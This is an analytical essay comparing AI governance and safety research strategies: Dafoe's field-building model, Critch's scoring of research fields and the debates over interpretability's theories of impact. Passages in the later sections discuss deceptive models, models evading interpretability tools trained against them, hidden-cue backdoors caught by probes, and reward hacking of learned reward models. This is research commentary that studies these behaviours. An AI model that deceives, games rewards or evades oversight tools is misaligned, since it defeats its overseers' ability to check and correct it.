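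This figure can change whether a project is worth funding. Suppose a project's written report is worth half of what the project costs. A funder who counts only the report should refuse. But if 80 percent of the project's value lies elsewhere, the whole project is worth five times as much as the report, or two and a half times its cost. The project breaks even if half of its value lies elsewhere. Funders who assume different proportions could therefore reach opposite decisions on many projects, and nobody has measured the proportion.

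Dafoe still thought that researchers might build the field best by focusing on good written work. He compared this to government funding of basic science, where officials award grants mainly on the merits of the research but justify the spending by its by-products, such as trained people and new companies. An outsider may therefore be unable to tell from a group's publications which model it follows. He also accepted that the product model becomes more suitable when a problem is urgent and well understood. Diplomats drafting the constitution of a new institution, for example, would need a text, although he thought they would still depend on experts' unwritten knowledge.

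### The argument from nuclear history

Dafoe supported the field-building model with Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable," which he applied to the international control of AI. He predicted that any plan written many years in advance would almost certainly fail, because too much depends on technical and political details that nobody can foresee. But trying to write one can still teach people things they can use when the time comes.

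Eisenhower's own example partly undermines the maxim. In the 1957 speech where he used it, he had just told a story about army training, which the blog post *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (2019) recounts. Before the First World War, American instructors used maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers decided that the region was irrelevant to American forces and replaced the maps with ones of the United States. A few years later, the army was fighting in Alsace-Lorraine, so a specific plan for the region might have been quite useful. According to the Eisenhower Library, the wording in the speech was "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything." WIST (2010), a collection of quotations, traces Dafoe's wording to a 1962 book by Richard Nixon.

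Dafoe's main historical evidence is the attempt to control nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard anticipate an arms race. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have known, including espionage, the technical details of bomb-making and the personalities of the officials. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer led the drafting of the most serious American proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which would have put a United Nations authority in charge of all dangerous nuclear activities. Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States in the negotiations, then added swift punishment for violators and an end to the Security Council veto on atomic matters. The Soviet Union responded with an incompatible plan. Dafoe concluded that a government in this position needs experts on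 many subjects who can adapt what they know and who have the trust of the people in power.

Oppenheimer's group wrote its plan for international control of the atomic bomb in early 1946, when the bomb already existed. The plan failed, even though the group had a commission from the State Department and excellent technical knowledge, which is roughly the arrangement Dafoe's field-building model recommends. The failure doesn't show that plans written years ahead fail, because nobody had written a detailed plan that early. According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), serious work on control started late, largely because the bomb was secret until Hiroshima.

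Zaidi and Dafoe called the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. American and Soviet interests conflicted around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. Better-prepared experts might not have changed the outcome. In the 2018 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe had already said that the episode was not "a clean, natural experiment" on whether binding international control could work.

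The history is more informative about what experts can contribute. Zaidi and Dafoe treated the whole period as a single observation and advised studying the events within it rather than relying mainly on the outcome. Some of those events support the case for field-building. Scientists warned that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years, and they were more accurate than General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project. The other members of Oppenheimer's group knew little about atomic energy and could not have written the plan without a scientist.

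Knowledge was of limited use without access, however. In January 1946, some American military planners assumed that they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. The first lesson listed in the slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (Dafoe, 2019) was that scientists can be politically powerful. But according to the later study, the atomic scientists had great public standing yet were outside President Truman's inner circle, and they had no effective response when Baruch took over their proposal.

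One mistake in the Acheson-Lilienthal plan also supports the product model. Oppenheimer hoped that "denaturing" nuclear fuel would make it useless for weapons but still usable in power stations, and this turned out to be technically impossible. A careful report on that question might have helped more than another adviser.

Nuclear weapons are an imperfect guide to AI. Zaidi and Dafoe pointed out that AI is much less secret than the early bomb, so people can spend years drafting and criticising plans in public, which weakens the case against early planning. But they also expected AI to be harder to verify and its risks harder to understand. They saw no obvious point at which more advanced AI would stop bringing strategic advantages, whereas a country gains little from more warheads once it can reliably retaliate. A plan for AI may therefore have to remain useful through more change than one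 for nuclear weapons, which supports Dafoe's view.

The failure of all early plans would not show that field-building works, since both could fail. To show that it works, someone would have to compare governments that had experts ready when a new technology arrived with governments that did not. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe cited as an example of successful cooperation, might be a good place to start.

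A treaty that worked and closely followed a plan written ten years earlier would count against Dafoe's prediction about plans. It is harder to think of an outcome that would count against field-building. Its supporters could credit the experts if countries agreed to control AI, and otherwise could say that the field was too small, that its experts lacked access or that the situation was hopeless. The verdict may also depend on when the outcome is judged. Negotiations had failed by the end of 1946, but the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan* notes that a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency was introducing partial controls in 1957.

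Supporters could make the claim testable by saying in advance which decisions people from the field would take part in, and how their advice would differ from what officials would otherwise hear. If officials consulted other people, or acted as they would have anyway, that would be evidence against the model. Influential experts who gave bad advice would be worse than no experts. Dafoe later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours, but we cannot tell from his appointment whether decisions there improved.

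### One project under both models

Suppose a political scientist and three junior researchers spend two years designing an international agency. Its inspectors would visit data centres to check that nobody was breaking an agreed limit on training the most powerful AI systems. They then publish a detailed proposal.

Under the product model, the project's value depends on that document. For it to help, governments have to start negotiating while its technical assumptions still hold, and negotiators have to find it, trust it and write a better treaty than they would have without it. If Dafoe is right about early plans, at least one of these steps will almost certainly fail. A funder should then turn the project down, or pay only for a narrower question whose answer will last longer, such as what inspectors could learn from a data centre's electricity use.

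Under the field-building model, the funder would also ask what the four researchers will be able to do afterward. They will have studied earlier inspection systems, learned how data centres work and met officials from several foreign ministries. The project could succeed even if its proposal is out of date within a year, because one of them might later help a delegation negotiate a better agreement. The funder would probably support the project, but might ask the team to hire someone who wants to work in government and to run a practice negotiation with diplomats.

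| | Product model | Field-building model |
|---|---|---|
| Main asset | A design that negotiators can use | People who can produce a design when talks begin |
| Likely verdict | Refuse, or narrow the question | Fund, and pay close attention to hiring |
| Good sign after two years | Outside engineers find no serious flaw in the proposal | Officials ask the researchers for advice on new questions |
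| Success after ten years | A treaty uses the design and works better because of it | Former team members improve what negotiators agree to |
| Failure | Negotiators ignore the proposal or find it obsolete | Team members leave the subject or never gain access |

The two measures can also give opposite results. If negotiators adopt the design after all four researchers have moved to unrelated jobs, the project has succeeded as a product but done little for the field. It has failed as a product but helped the field if nobody reads the proposal and one of the researchers becomes a trusted adviser to a foreign minister. A funder who waits until the end to choose a measure can pick whichever makes the grant look better, so it would be fairer to specify the measure and a date for checking it in the grant agreement.

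## Rating research fields against each other

The funder in the inspection example had one project to judge, but a student choosing a doctoral topic has to compare whole fields, which may reduce risk in quite different ways. Critch attempted this comparison in 2020. He first wrote a long report with David Krueger, in which they chose not to rank anything. Five months later, he published a forum post that gave each of ten fields a score out of ten.

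### Twenty-nine directions and a ladder of delegation

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, described 29 technical research directions and asked how each might help prevent human extinction. They defined *prepotent* AI by its effects because they did not want to assume that a dangerous system must be superintelligent. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try.

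A fairly narrow system could meet this definition. A virus can kill a far more intelligent animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, and machines that replicated quickly might overwhelm people in a similar way. Critch and Krueger thought that prepotent AI would probably be deadly unless people worked hard to make it safe. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures, clean air, water and complicated food, so most large changes to the planet would kill us. Machines can already operate under the sea and on Mars. Critch and Krueger admitted they could not say how much safety work would be enough.

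The report is organised around *delegation*, in which people hand tasks to AI systems. In *single/single* delegation, one person or one well-organised institution relies on one system. Critch and Krueger compared this to a chief executive, Alice, and an employee, Bob. Alice has to understand what Bob can do, explain what she wants, and be able to cancel his building access if he starts behaving erratically. They called these abilities comprehension, instruction and control, and looked for research that would improve each.

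The next types of delegation add more systems, more people or both. Alice might direct many AI systems (*single/multi*), or a committee might share one system (*multi/single*), which might run only if every member enters a password. In *multi/multi* delegation, many people and organisations use many systems that affect one another.

Critch and Krueger doubted that a single party would control a single powerful AI system for long. Outsiders would want a share in controlling any such system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have good commercial reasons to sell copies, and rivals would imitate it. Critch and Krueger cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing firms' trading algorithms, as a warning about what can happen next.

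Progress on the lower rungs can therefore help researchers while harming everyone else. Suppose a breakthrough allows any company to build an assistant that reliably serves its user. This would help researchers who study how many such assistants interact. But if companies released the assistants immediately, they would start interacting before anyone understood how such interactions work. Critch and Krueger advised researchers to consider the benefits to research separately from the benefits of deployment.

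For each research direction, Critch and Krueger described a scenario in which the work would reduce risk, and then its possible side effects. Transparency tools, for example, might reveal that a system is dangerous before its developers release it. But the same tools might let engineers build more complex systems than they otherwise could, and then fail on the most powerful ones. A system rewarded for explanations that people find convincing might learn to deceive them. Critch and Krueger called their method of assessment "highly rudimentary" and did not argue for any order of priority.

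### Ten fields and fifty scores

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) set priorities among research fields by scoring their helpfulness, educational value and neglect. He called the scores "entirely subjective". *Helpfulness* is how much a field's results would help existential safety, given that people with other aims will use them too. *Educational value* is how much a researcher worried about existential risk would learn by working in the field. *Neglect* compares a field's technical progress with the progress Critch thought necessary, so a fashionable field can still be neglected.

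Researchers in out-of-distribution robustness try to keep systems reliable when conditions differ from those in training. Agent foundations is the mathematical theory of agents and their decisions, and multi-agent reinforcement learning is the training of several AI agents that interact. In preference learning, researchers infer what people want in a form that an AI system can use as guidance. Side-effect minimisation is the study of how to stop a system from doing damage while it pursues a task. Computational social choice covers algorithms, such as voting rules, that turn many people's views into a group decision. Work on accountability makes it easier to hold people or institutions responsible for what machine learning systems do.

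In the second column, the number of people comes before the number of AI systems. All other columns are out of ten.

| Field | People/systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect 2015 | Neglect 2020 | Neglect 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Zero/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | Zero/single | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Zero/multi | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
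| Preference learning | Single/single | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Single/single | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | Single/single | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Single/single | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Multi/single | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Multi/single | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Multi/multi | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

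Average helpfulness rises with the number of people a field considers, from 2 for the three fields with no people to 4.75 for the four single/single fields and 7 for the three with many people. But the single/single scores range from 1 to 8, and interpretability ties with accountability for the top score, so the number of people explains only part of the ranking.

Someone deciding where to work might, for example, multiply each field's helpfulness score by its 2020 neglect score, though Critch never combined the scores himself. Accountability comes first with 56, followed by interpretability with 48 and computational social choice with 35. Agent foundations and human-robot interaction have 24 each, side-effect minimisation 20, fairness 18, multi-agent reinforcement learning 8 and robustness 3. Preference learning comes last with 1.

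The product deserves little weight, because multiplying the scores counts an 8 as exactly twice as good as a 4 and leaves out how much one more researcher could achieve. Critch also said that for readers hoping to have a large influence on a small field, he would have lowered human-robot interaction's 2020 neglect score to about 3, which would reduce its product to 18. A single number can also hide a disagreement. The commenter Raemon was surprised to learn that agent foundations had scored 3 because the work could be both very helpful and harmful. The table had made it look merely unimportant.

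A field's educational value can differ sharply from its helpfulness. Accountability scored 8 for helpfulness but only 3 for educational value, because so little technical work existed. Agent foundations scored 3 for helpfulness and 8 for educational value. A student who accepted Dafoe's field-building model might reasonably start in agent foundations and move to accountability later.

### The reasoning behind the scores

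Critch thought technical research could contribute to existential safety mainly by helping society govern AI. A *governance demand* is social or political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid some effect on society, for example to make AI fair or to keep it from causing human extinction. Researchers can *anticipate* a demand years ahead and start publishing ways to meet it. The published methods *legitimise* the demand, because lawmakers and professional bodies are reluctant to require something that looks impossible. Companies can later use the methods to *fulfil* it.

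Suppose the public wants banks' lending models to treat applicants fairly. If the necessary algorithms are ten years away, a bank can say that nobody could comply. That excuse is much weaker if the algorithms are one year away, and weaker still if they already exist. Critch warned researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions were, because people would then stop believing such claims.

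Critch thought that work on fairness and interpretability met existing demands, and that interpretability could also help rival countries understand each other's AI systems well enough to agree on treaties. He thought the demand for computational social choice would come later. He expected companies to sell AI systems that reliably serve their users, because selling them would be more profitable and popular than hoarding them. Events would then move too fast for people to monitor, so algorithms would have to help govern other algorithms, and somebody would need to work out how the governing algorithms should combine people's wishes. Critch did not want to leave this to future AI systems, because people would then be less able to check whether the answers were reasonable.

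Critch compared AI with pharmaceuticals when he discussed accountability. A drug company needs certification before it develops synthetic viruses, and outside auditors check that it follows safety protocols. In 2020, a technology company could develop almost any algorithm in a private laboratory. He hoped that researchers who worried about black-box models would start to worry about black-box companies as well. This step in the argument is weak, since a researcher can spend a career on accountable models without questioning an employer.

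Agent foundations received a lower score despite an argument for its importance. If people delegate a million tasks to AI systems and any one of them could cause a catastrophe, they need to be about 99.99994 percent sure that each task is safe to be even 55 percent sure that all of them are, because 0.9999994 multiplied by itself a million times is about 0.55. That level of confidence probably requires a very good theory of agents. But a theory that good could also help advertisers control public opinion.

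Robustness and preference learning received the lowest scores because companies already had strong reasons to pay for both. Critch thought that progress in these fields, and in alignment generally, would mostly lead to earlier deployment and leave less time to negotiate treaties. He thought alignment might help in two ways. It could serve as a metaphor for making AI's global effects compatible with human survival, or people could use aligned systems to make the world safer through the systems' sheer capability. He described the second as "essentially aiming to take over the world" and did not want to encourage it.

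### Does reliability research only bring deployment forward?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, questioned this in the comments. He had an interest in the answer, since Critch had listed one of his preference-learning papers as an example. He suspected that Critch was assuming companies release a system as soon as it reaches a fixed level of reliability. Christiano found it more plausible that they weigh reliability together with other qualities, such as speed, and release the system when the total is high enough.

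To see the difference, suppose reliability and speed both start at zero and rise by one point a year. Under Critch's assumption, a company releases its system when reliability reaches 6, in year six. Under Christiano's, it waits until the two scores add up to 12, also in year six. Now suppose research makes reliability rise twice as fast.

- Under Critch's assumption, the system comes out in year three, and its reliability is still 6.
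- Under Christiano's assumption, it comes out in year four with a reliability of 8 and a speed of 4.

Release comes earlier in both cases, but only under Christiano's assumption does the public get a more reliable system in return.

Critch replied that Christiano had understood him correctly, and that reliability so dominates real deployment decisions that it is roughly right to treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data. How much reliability matters probably varies by product, since an aircraft maker has to meet a fixed standard while the maker of a chat application can trade some reliability for speed.

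In a later talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger described a related problem as the "ditch of danger". Companies have little reason to deploy a badly aligned system. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful enough that they have a huge incentive to deploy it, although it is still not trustworthy. On this account, a little progress in alignment could be worse than none, but much more progress might still solve the problem.

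Christiano also thought Critch had overlooked a direct path. AI systems might try to do things that nobody wants, which could be disastrous if they were much more competent than people. Developers could prevent some of this if they had better control over what their systems were trying to do. Christiano asked which part of the argument Critch rejected.

Critch did not answer that question directly, but in reply to another of Christiano's comments, he argued that giving everyone a loyal AI system would "turn up the volume" on individual agency without making society any healthier. He argued that systems also have to fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial, or people will fight over what the systems are doing. Critch wrote that most of his probability of human extinction from advanced AI came from these wider societal failures. That explains why he would rank alignment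 below governance, but it doesn't fully explain a score of 1, because an extinction risk is worth reducing even if it is the smaller part of the total.

Christiano agreed that institutions needed improving. But he expected firms and governments to use aligned AI themselves, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people to reform institutions.

Other commenters used Critch's own theory of impact to defend alignment. Nisan suggested that better alignment techniques might legitimise a demand that companies not sell products that do things literally nobody wants. Rohin Shah expected most governance demands to be for some loosely defined property, such as fairness. A company would need something close to preference learning to train a system to have that property, and robustness research to make sure the system kept it in new situations. Critch replied to neither in the thread.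 Their objection seems to us more damaging than the dispute about deployment, because someone can accept all of Critch's views on governance and still want to raise the two lowest scores.

If Christiano's deployment assumption justified a helpfulness of 8 for robustness and preference learning, the same as interpretability, the average for the fields with no people would rise from 2 to 4.3, and the average for the single/single fields would rise from 4.75 to 6.5. Christiano gave no numbers, so the 8s are only illustrative. With them, the single/single average would be close to the 7 for fields with many people, and much of the pattern in Critch's table would disappear.

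The products change less. The middle column below shows them with only the helpfulness scores raised. The last column shows them with both fields' 2020 neglect scores also raised to 6, again matching interpretability.

| Field | Original product | Helpfulness raised | Neglect raised too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Interpretability | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Computational social choice | 35 | 35 | 35 |
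| Agent foundations | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Human-robot interaction | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Fairness | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 3 | 24 | 48 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 8 | 48 |

Raising only the helpfulness scores doesn't change the top three. Even the maximum helpfulness score of 10 would give robustness a product of only 30 and preference learning 10. But Critch defined neglect relative to how much progress is necessary, so someone who thinks that reliability research makes deployed systems safer will want much more of it and will also rate it as more neglected. When both scores rise, the two fields tie for second place. The product therefore counts a field's importance twice, and one disputed assumption about deployment can move preference learning from the bottom almost to the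 top.

### Bad demands and low-tech oversight

Daniel Filan objected that Critch seemed to treat governance demands as generally good, though many are not. Established companies sometimes capture their regulator and obtain rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. People who know little about an activity may also regulate it badly. Critch had praised the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a law on how organisations handle personal data, for establishing that the public could bargain with technology companies at all. Filan replied that the European Union is not the same as the people of Europe, and that the details of its rules matter a great deal.

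Filan accepted that letting more people make demands of AI companies would probably help with existential safety in particular, because almost everyone wants humanity to survive and outsiders may be less biased about a company's dangers. Critch answered that he valued the regulation because it had started a process that governments could improve. He felt similarly about fairness research, since people fight less when things are fairer. But he agreed with Filan that researchers should work on the demands that are actually legitimate. This adds a step to the theory of impact, because someone has to judge which demands are legitimate, and computer scientists have no special skill at that.

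Koen Holtman doubted that oversight depended on new research. He had worked for a company that made medical equipment, some of which can contain AI algorithms. To sell such a product, a company has to document its development and quality checks. The regulator can audit the records and keep the product off the market. Holtman argued that governments could impose the same duties on companies that build powerful AI for other purposes, and that "no technical innovation would be necessary." He therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability lower than Critch did, but ranked corrigibility, the study of systems that accept correction and shutdown, higher because he saw no low-tech substitute for it. Critch did not reply to him in the thread.

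If we halved the helpfulness ratings of those three fields to reflect Holtman's point, accountability would fall to 28 and interpretability to 24, and computational social choice would lead with 35. Halving may be too harsh, because Holtman's argument is much stronger for demands about records and procedures than for demands about how a system will behave. An auditor needs no new science to check that a company ran its tests, but cannot easily tell whether the tests would have caught a dangerous system. Medical regulators can ask for trials on patients, but nobody can run a comparable trial of whether an AI system would cause a catastrophe.

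### The 2030 forecasts in 2026

Critch expected the neglect of preference learning to fall from 1 in 2020 to 0 in 2030. Preference learning has since become a standard part of training language models. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a *reward model* learns to predict their choices. A common version gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))). If A scores one point higher, that probability is about 73 percent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores.

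Critch was right that commercial interest would keep the field busy. It is less clear whether its progress is adequate. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes biases in reward models and continued reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what people want. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that reward hacking is easier against a learned reward model than against a fixed check.

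Developers have responded partly by using preference learning less. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that they can replace the reward model with a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs code. For open-ended tasks, some have a second language model grade answers against a list of criteria, called a rubric. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this makes training depend heavily on the quality of the grader. For mathematics and code, developers kept reinforcement learning and dropped the learned preferences, whereas Critch had imagined that a new training method might replace reinforcement learning and that preference learning would soon adapt to it.

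A neglect score of 0 would mean that preference learning had made all the progress it needed, which is hard to defend while reward models remain this easy to fool. Critch could still defend that score by arguing that existential safety never needed much from the field. He measured neglect against his own view of what was necessary, so two people could agree on every fact about the field in 2026 and still give it different scores.

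The same evidence bears on Critch's forecast for robustness, which he expected to fall from 3 to 1. As a language model is trained, its answers become unlike those the reward model learned from, a typical out-of-distribution problem. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* reports that reward models for mathematics are brittle. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix this and had not done so by 2026, so strong incentives may be a poorer guide to progress than Critch assumed.

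It is harder to say whether preference learning brought deployment forward. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, and its rapid spread after November 2022 fits Critch's prediction. But ChatGPT also gave the public a free, simple way to talk to a strong language model. Training on well-written example conversations alone might have produced something almost as popular.

Interpretability's neglect score falls from 6 in 2020 to 2 in 2030, tying with multi-agent reinforcement learning for the largest drop in the table. Critch expected companies to develop interpretability because they would need it to improve their own products. Using the 2030 figures lowers its product from 48 to 16 and moves it from second to joint fifth, behind accountability (40), computational social choice (28), agent foundations (21) and human-robot interaction (18). A student starting a long career in 2020 might reasonably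 have given more weight to the 2030 figures, although researchers still dispute how much interpretability has achieved.

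## Testing the claimed benefits of one field: interpretability

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and why the model produces its outputs. Critch gave it one of his two highest scores for helpfulness, partly because it might be used in treaties between rivals. In 2022 Neel Nanda, who then worked on interpretability at Anthropic, published *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability*, which collects about twenty arguments he had heard for why the work would reduce existential risk. A small discussion group rated these arguments and gave the lowest rating to the idea that interpretability would help rivals trust each other.

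### About twenty reasons to look inside

Most of the arguments fall into four groups:

- *Detecting misalignment.* Auditors could examine a finished model before its release. They could also look only for signs of deception, which Nanda thought would require much less understanding.
- *Helping people coordinate.* Developers could check each other's systems, regulators could write rules that rely on audits, and a clear example of a deceptive model might persuade sceptics to slow down.
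- *Improving training.* Engineers could reward a model for doing the right thing for the right reasons, or notice a problem while the model was still too weak to hide it.
- *Predicting future systems.* Researchers might find laws that describe how models change as they grow, and so get some warning of sudden jumps in ability.

A few arguments fit none of these groups. One is that people might study a model's internals to learn what it has worked out, without ever deploying it ("microscope AI"). Another is that understanding black-box systems may not need a theory of impact at all. The discussion group's favourite argument was that interpretability would speed up all other alignment research. Nanda warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

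Each entry on the list is only a sentence or two long. Written out in full, the case for auditing a finished model looks like this:

1. A company trains a model with aims its developers did not intend, and ordinary tests miss the problem.
2. Auditors examine the model with tools that work on a system of that size.
3. They find evidence of the problem, and the company's executives believe it.
4. The executives hold the model back.
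5. Engineers work out what went wrong and train a safe replacement, or the company persuades its rivals to stop too.
6. Nobody else releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

In the comments on Nanda's longlist, Rohin Shah doubted the last steps of the argument for audits. He argued that auditing a safe model changes nothing, and that if a careful company holds back a dangerous one, a less careful company may release something similar. Charlie Steiner added that engineers who don't understand a failure will probably repeat it when they train a replacement. A year later, Shah thought he had understated the value of audits, since rivals who know that a company checks its models thoroughly may feel less pressure to race.

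Shah preferred to use the tools during training:

1. The usual training methods would produce a deceptive model.
2. A tool can tell deceptive processing from honest processing early in training.
3. Engineers add the tool's reading to the score that training tries to improve.
4. The model becomes honest, rather than learning to deceive in ways the tool can't detect.
5. Every company able to build such a model does the same.

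He thought fewer things had to go right in this chain, although it also depends on other developers. Nanda expected step 4 to fail because training against a tool would break the tool. He had more hope for audits, since a model that has never received feedback on its internal processing would have no practice at disguising it. Others replied that a model would have to deceive clumsily before it could deceive well, and that the tool would catch it at the clumsy stage. If Nanda was right, using a tool in training may ruin it for the final audit, so these two benefits partly compete.

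The benefits also depend on each other, so the length of the list is misleading. Suppose each of twenty theories has a 10 percent chance of working. If they are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. But nearly all of them require tools that give reliable results on large models. If the chance of getting such tools is 20 percent, and each theory would then have a 50 percent chance of working, each theory still has a 10 percent chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is only about 20 percent, and adding another twenty theories would barely change it.

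### Segerie's three tests

After the AI safety teacher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gave a talk on interpretability, someone in the audience asked him what the point of it was. He had been sending many students into the field. At one training program in June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects were about interpretability. That August, he went through Nanda's list almost item by item in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023).

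His main test was to compare each benefit with the best way of getting it without interpretability. He thought the alternative would usually win.

| Claimed benefit | Segerie's alternative |
|---|---|
| Predicting future systems | Measure how models behave, and follow new research |
| Auditing for misalignment | Question the model and test its behaviour |
| Detecting deception | Try to trick the model, check its answers for consistency, and monitor its written reasoning |
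| Giving better feedback in training | Train the model to reason step by step, and supervise the steps |
| Helping developers coordinate | Work on governance, and talk to experts directly |

Nanda had supported the claim about prediction with *induction heads*, components that let a language model continue a pattern it has already seen. They appear rather suddenly in training, which suggests that models may gain abilities quickly. Segerie replied that researchers could see the sudden change by regularly testing whether the model could copy a random sequence, and that looking inside the model only showed which components had appeared at the same time.

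Segerie also wanted researchers to take goals one at a time. Someone who mainly wants better regulation should ask what would improve regulation most, even though a project that helps slightly with auditing, regulation and scientific understanding can look attractive.

Finally, Segerie asked what success would look like. One proposal was to list every *feature* in a model, meaning every concept it represents internally, and check the list for dangerous ones. Segerie thought this could not work even in principle, because a feature that responds to pictures of guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. Full reverse engineering also seemed remote. In a study of GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by later standards, researchers explained why it completed a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John", but not why it was considering those two names.

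Ryan Greenblatt proposed a numerical standard for success in mechanistic interpretability, which builds up explanations from a model's smallest components. He thought researchers should be able to pick almost any part of a model at random and explain about 90 percent of what training had put there. For a model with a trillion parameters, the whole explanation would be at least 100 million words long, or 200,000 pages. He judged the field to be very far from this standard. Even for hand-picked parts, a model rebuilt from researchers' explanations usually performed worse than a much smaller ordinary model. His standard may be too strict, but researchers can check whether they have met it.

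Segerie had warned that interpretability might help people build more capable AI, and that training a model against an interpretability tool teaches the model to evade it. Shah, whose colleagues at Google DeepMind did this kind of work, objected that both warnings apply to almost any technique for building aligned models. He also described his team's work as a bet on new abilities whose uses would become clear later. Richard Ngo rejected working backward from uses at all, arguing that nobody can foresee what a major discovery will make possible, but he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing the field.

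A single plausible counterexample is also enough to refute a sweeping critique. Deception is a large-scale pattern of behaviour, and perhaps only a few such patterns are active when a model produces any given word. If so, auditors might be able to check for deception without the work of understanding every component, much as an engineer can judge a bridge by its beams without modelling the crystals in the steel. Nobody has shown that models work this way. The possibility is a good reason for some people to study interpretability, but it is little help in deciding how many should.

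### Segerie grades himself

When the forum later reviewed its best posts of 2023, Segerie revisited his claims and said how confident he still was in each. The table gives a selection.

| Verdict | Claim |
|---|---|
| Kept (over 90 percent confident) | Interpretability does not reliably predict future systems. Reverse engineering is not making much progress. |
| Probably right (70 to 90 percent) | Attracting people to AI safety is the field's best theory of impact. Its results give a false sense of control. |
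| Unsure (30 to 70 percent) | It is usually better to do without interpretability. Detecting deception with it is out of reach. Listing a model's features will not work. |
| Probably wrong (10 to 30 percent) | Interpretability could be harmful, because successful work would also make AI more capable. |
| Withdrawn (under 10 percent) | The world is too uncoordinated for researchers to publish this work. |

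New results had changed his mind about feasibility. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into features, worked much better than he had expected. He was also impressed that *probes*, simple classifiers applied to that activity, could detect models that researchers had trained to misbehave on a hidden cue.

Segerie was still inclined to accept the comparison with alternatives, because he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a realistic task outside interpretability itself. The same review cites a possible exception, a company's report that controlling a model through its features worked better than prompting when the prompts were very long, but he suspected that this might be a toy example. On deception, he replaced "out of reach" with the weaker claim that auditing is currently much simpler without interpretability. The first major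 demonstrations of deceptive AI had come from observing models' behavior.

Segerie graded his own claims, and someone else might have been harsher or kinder. He could grade them because most described something that would or would not happen, whereas Nanda's entries mostly described what interpretability *might* do. Nanda later wrote that he had compiled the list in one to three hours and that its main point, that the work could help in many ways, still stood. He thought it better to keep many theories in mind than to plan backward from one fragile theory. That is sensible advice for an individual researcher, but almost no result would contradict his list, so a funder can't learn much from it.

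### Nanda's team changes course

Nanda later moved to Google DeepMind, where he led a mechanistic interpretability team. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had given up on complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team was disappointed with both its own progress and other people's.

Sparse autoencoders were the team's main example. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress mainly by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce a model's original activity. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew what a given level of error meant for safety. The team learned more once they tried to use the features. They had predicted that a classifier built from features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Features also worked poorly for removing knowledge from a model. They were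 good for finding things nobody was looking for, such as an internal signal for whether the model can recall facts about a person. The team concluded that the technique was useful but did not justify the effort the field was putting into it.

The team's remedy was the *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. If the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful systems, the proxy might be to train a model with a hidden aim and see whether researchers who don't know the aim can discover it. The team would accept a proxy only if success on it would make them think they were closer to the goal. They also warned that a proxy can be misleading, since a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now" could score perfectly on the proxy but miss every strategic lie.

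The team starts its projects in one of two ways. A *focused* project chains backward from a theory of change to an intermediate goal and then to a proxy task. An *exploratory* project chains forward from a "robustly useful setting", meaning one that looks valuable from several points of view, such as real cases of deception by deployed models. Researchers follow their curiosity there for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then have to find a task that confirms what they think they learned. If they can't, they may extend the period once but should otherwise stop.

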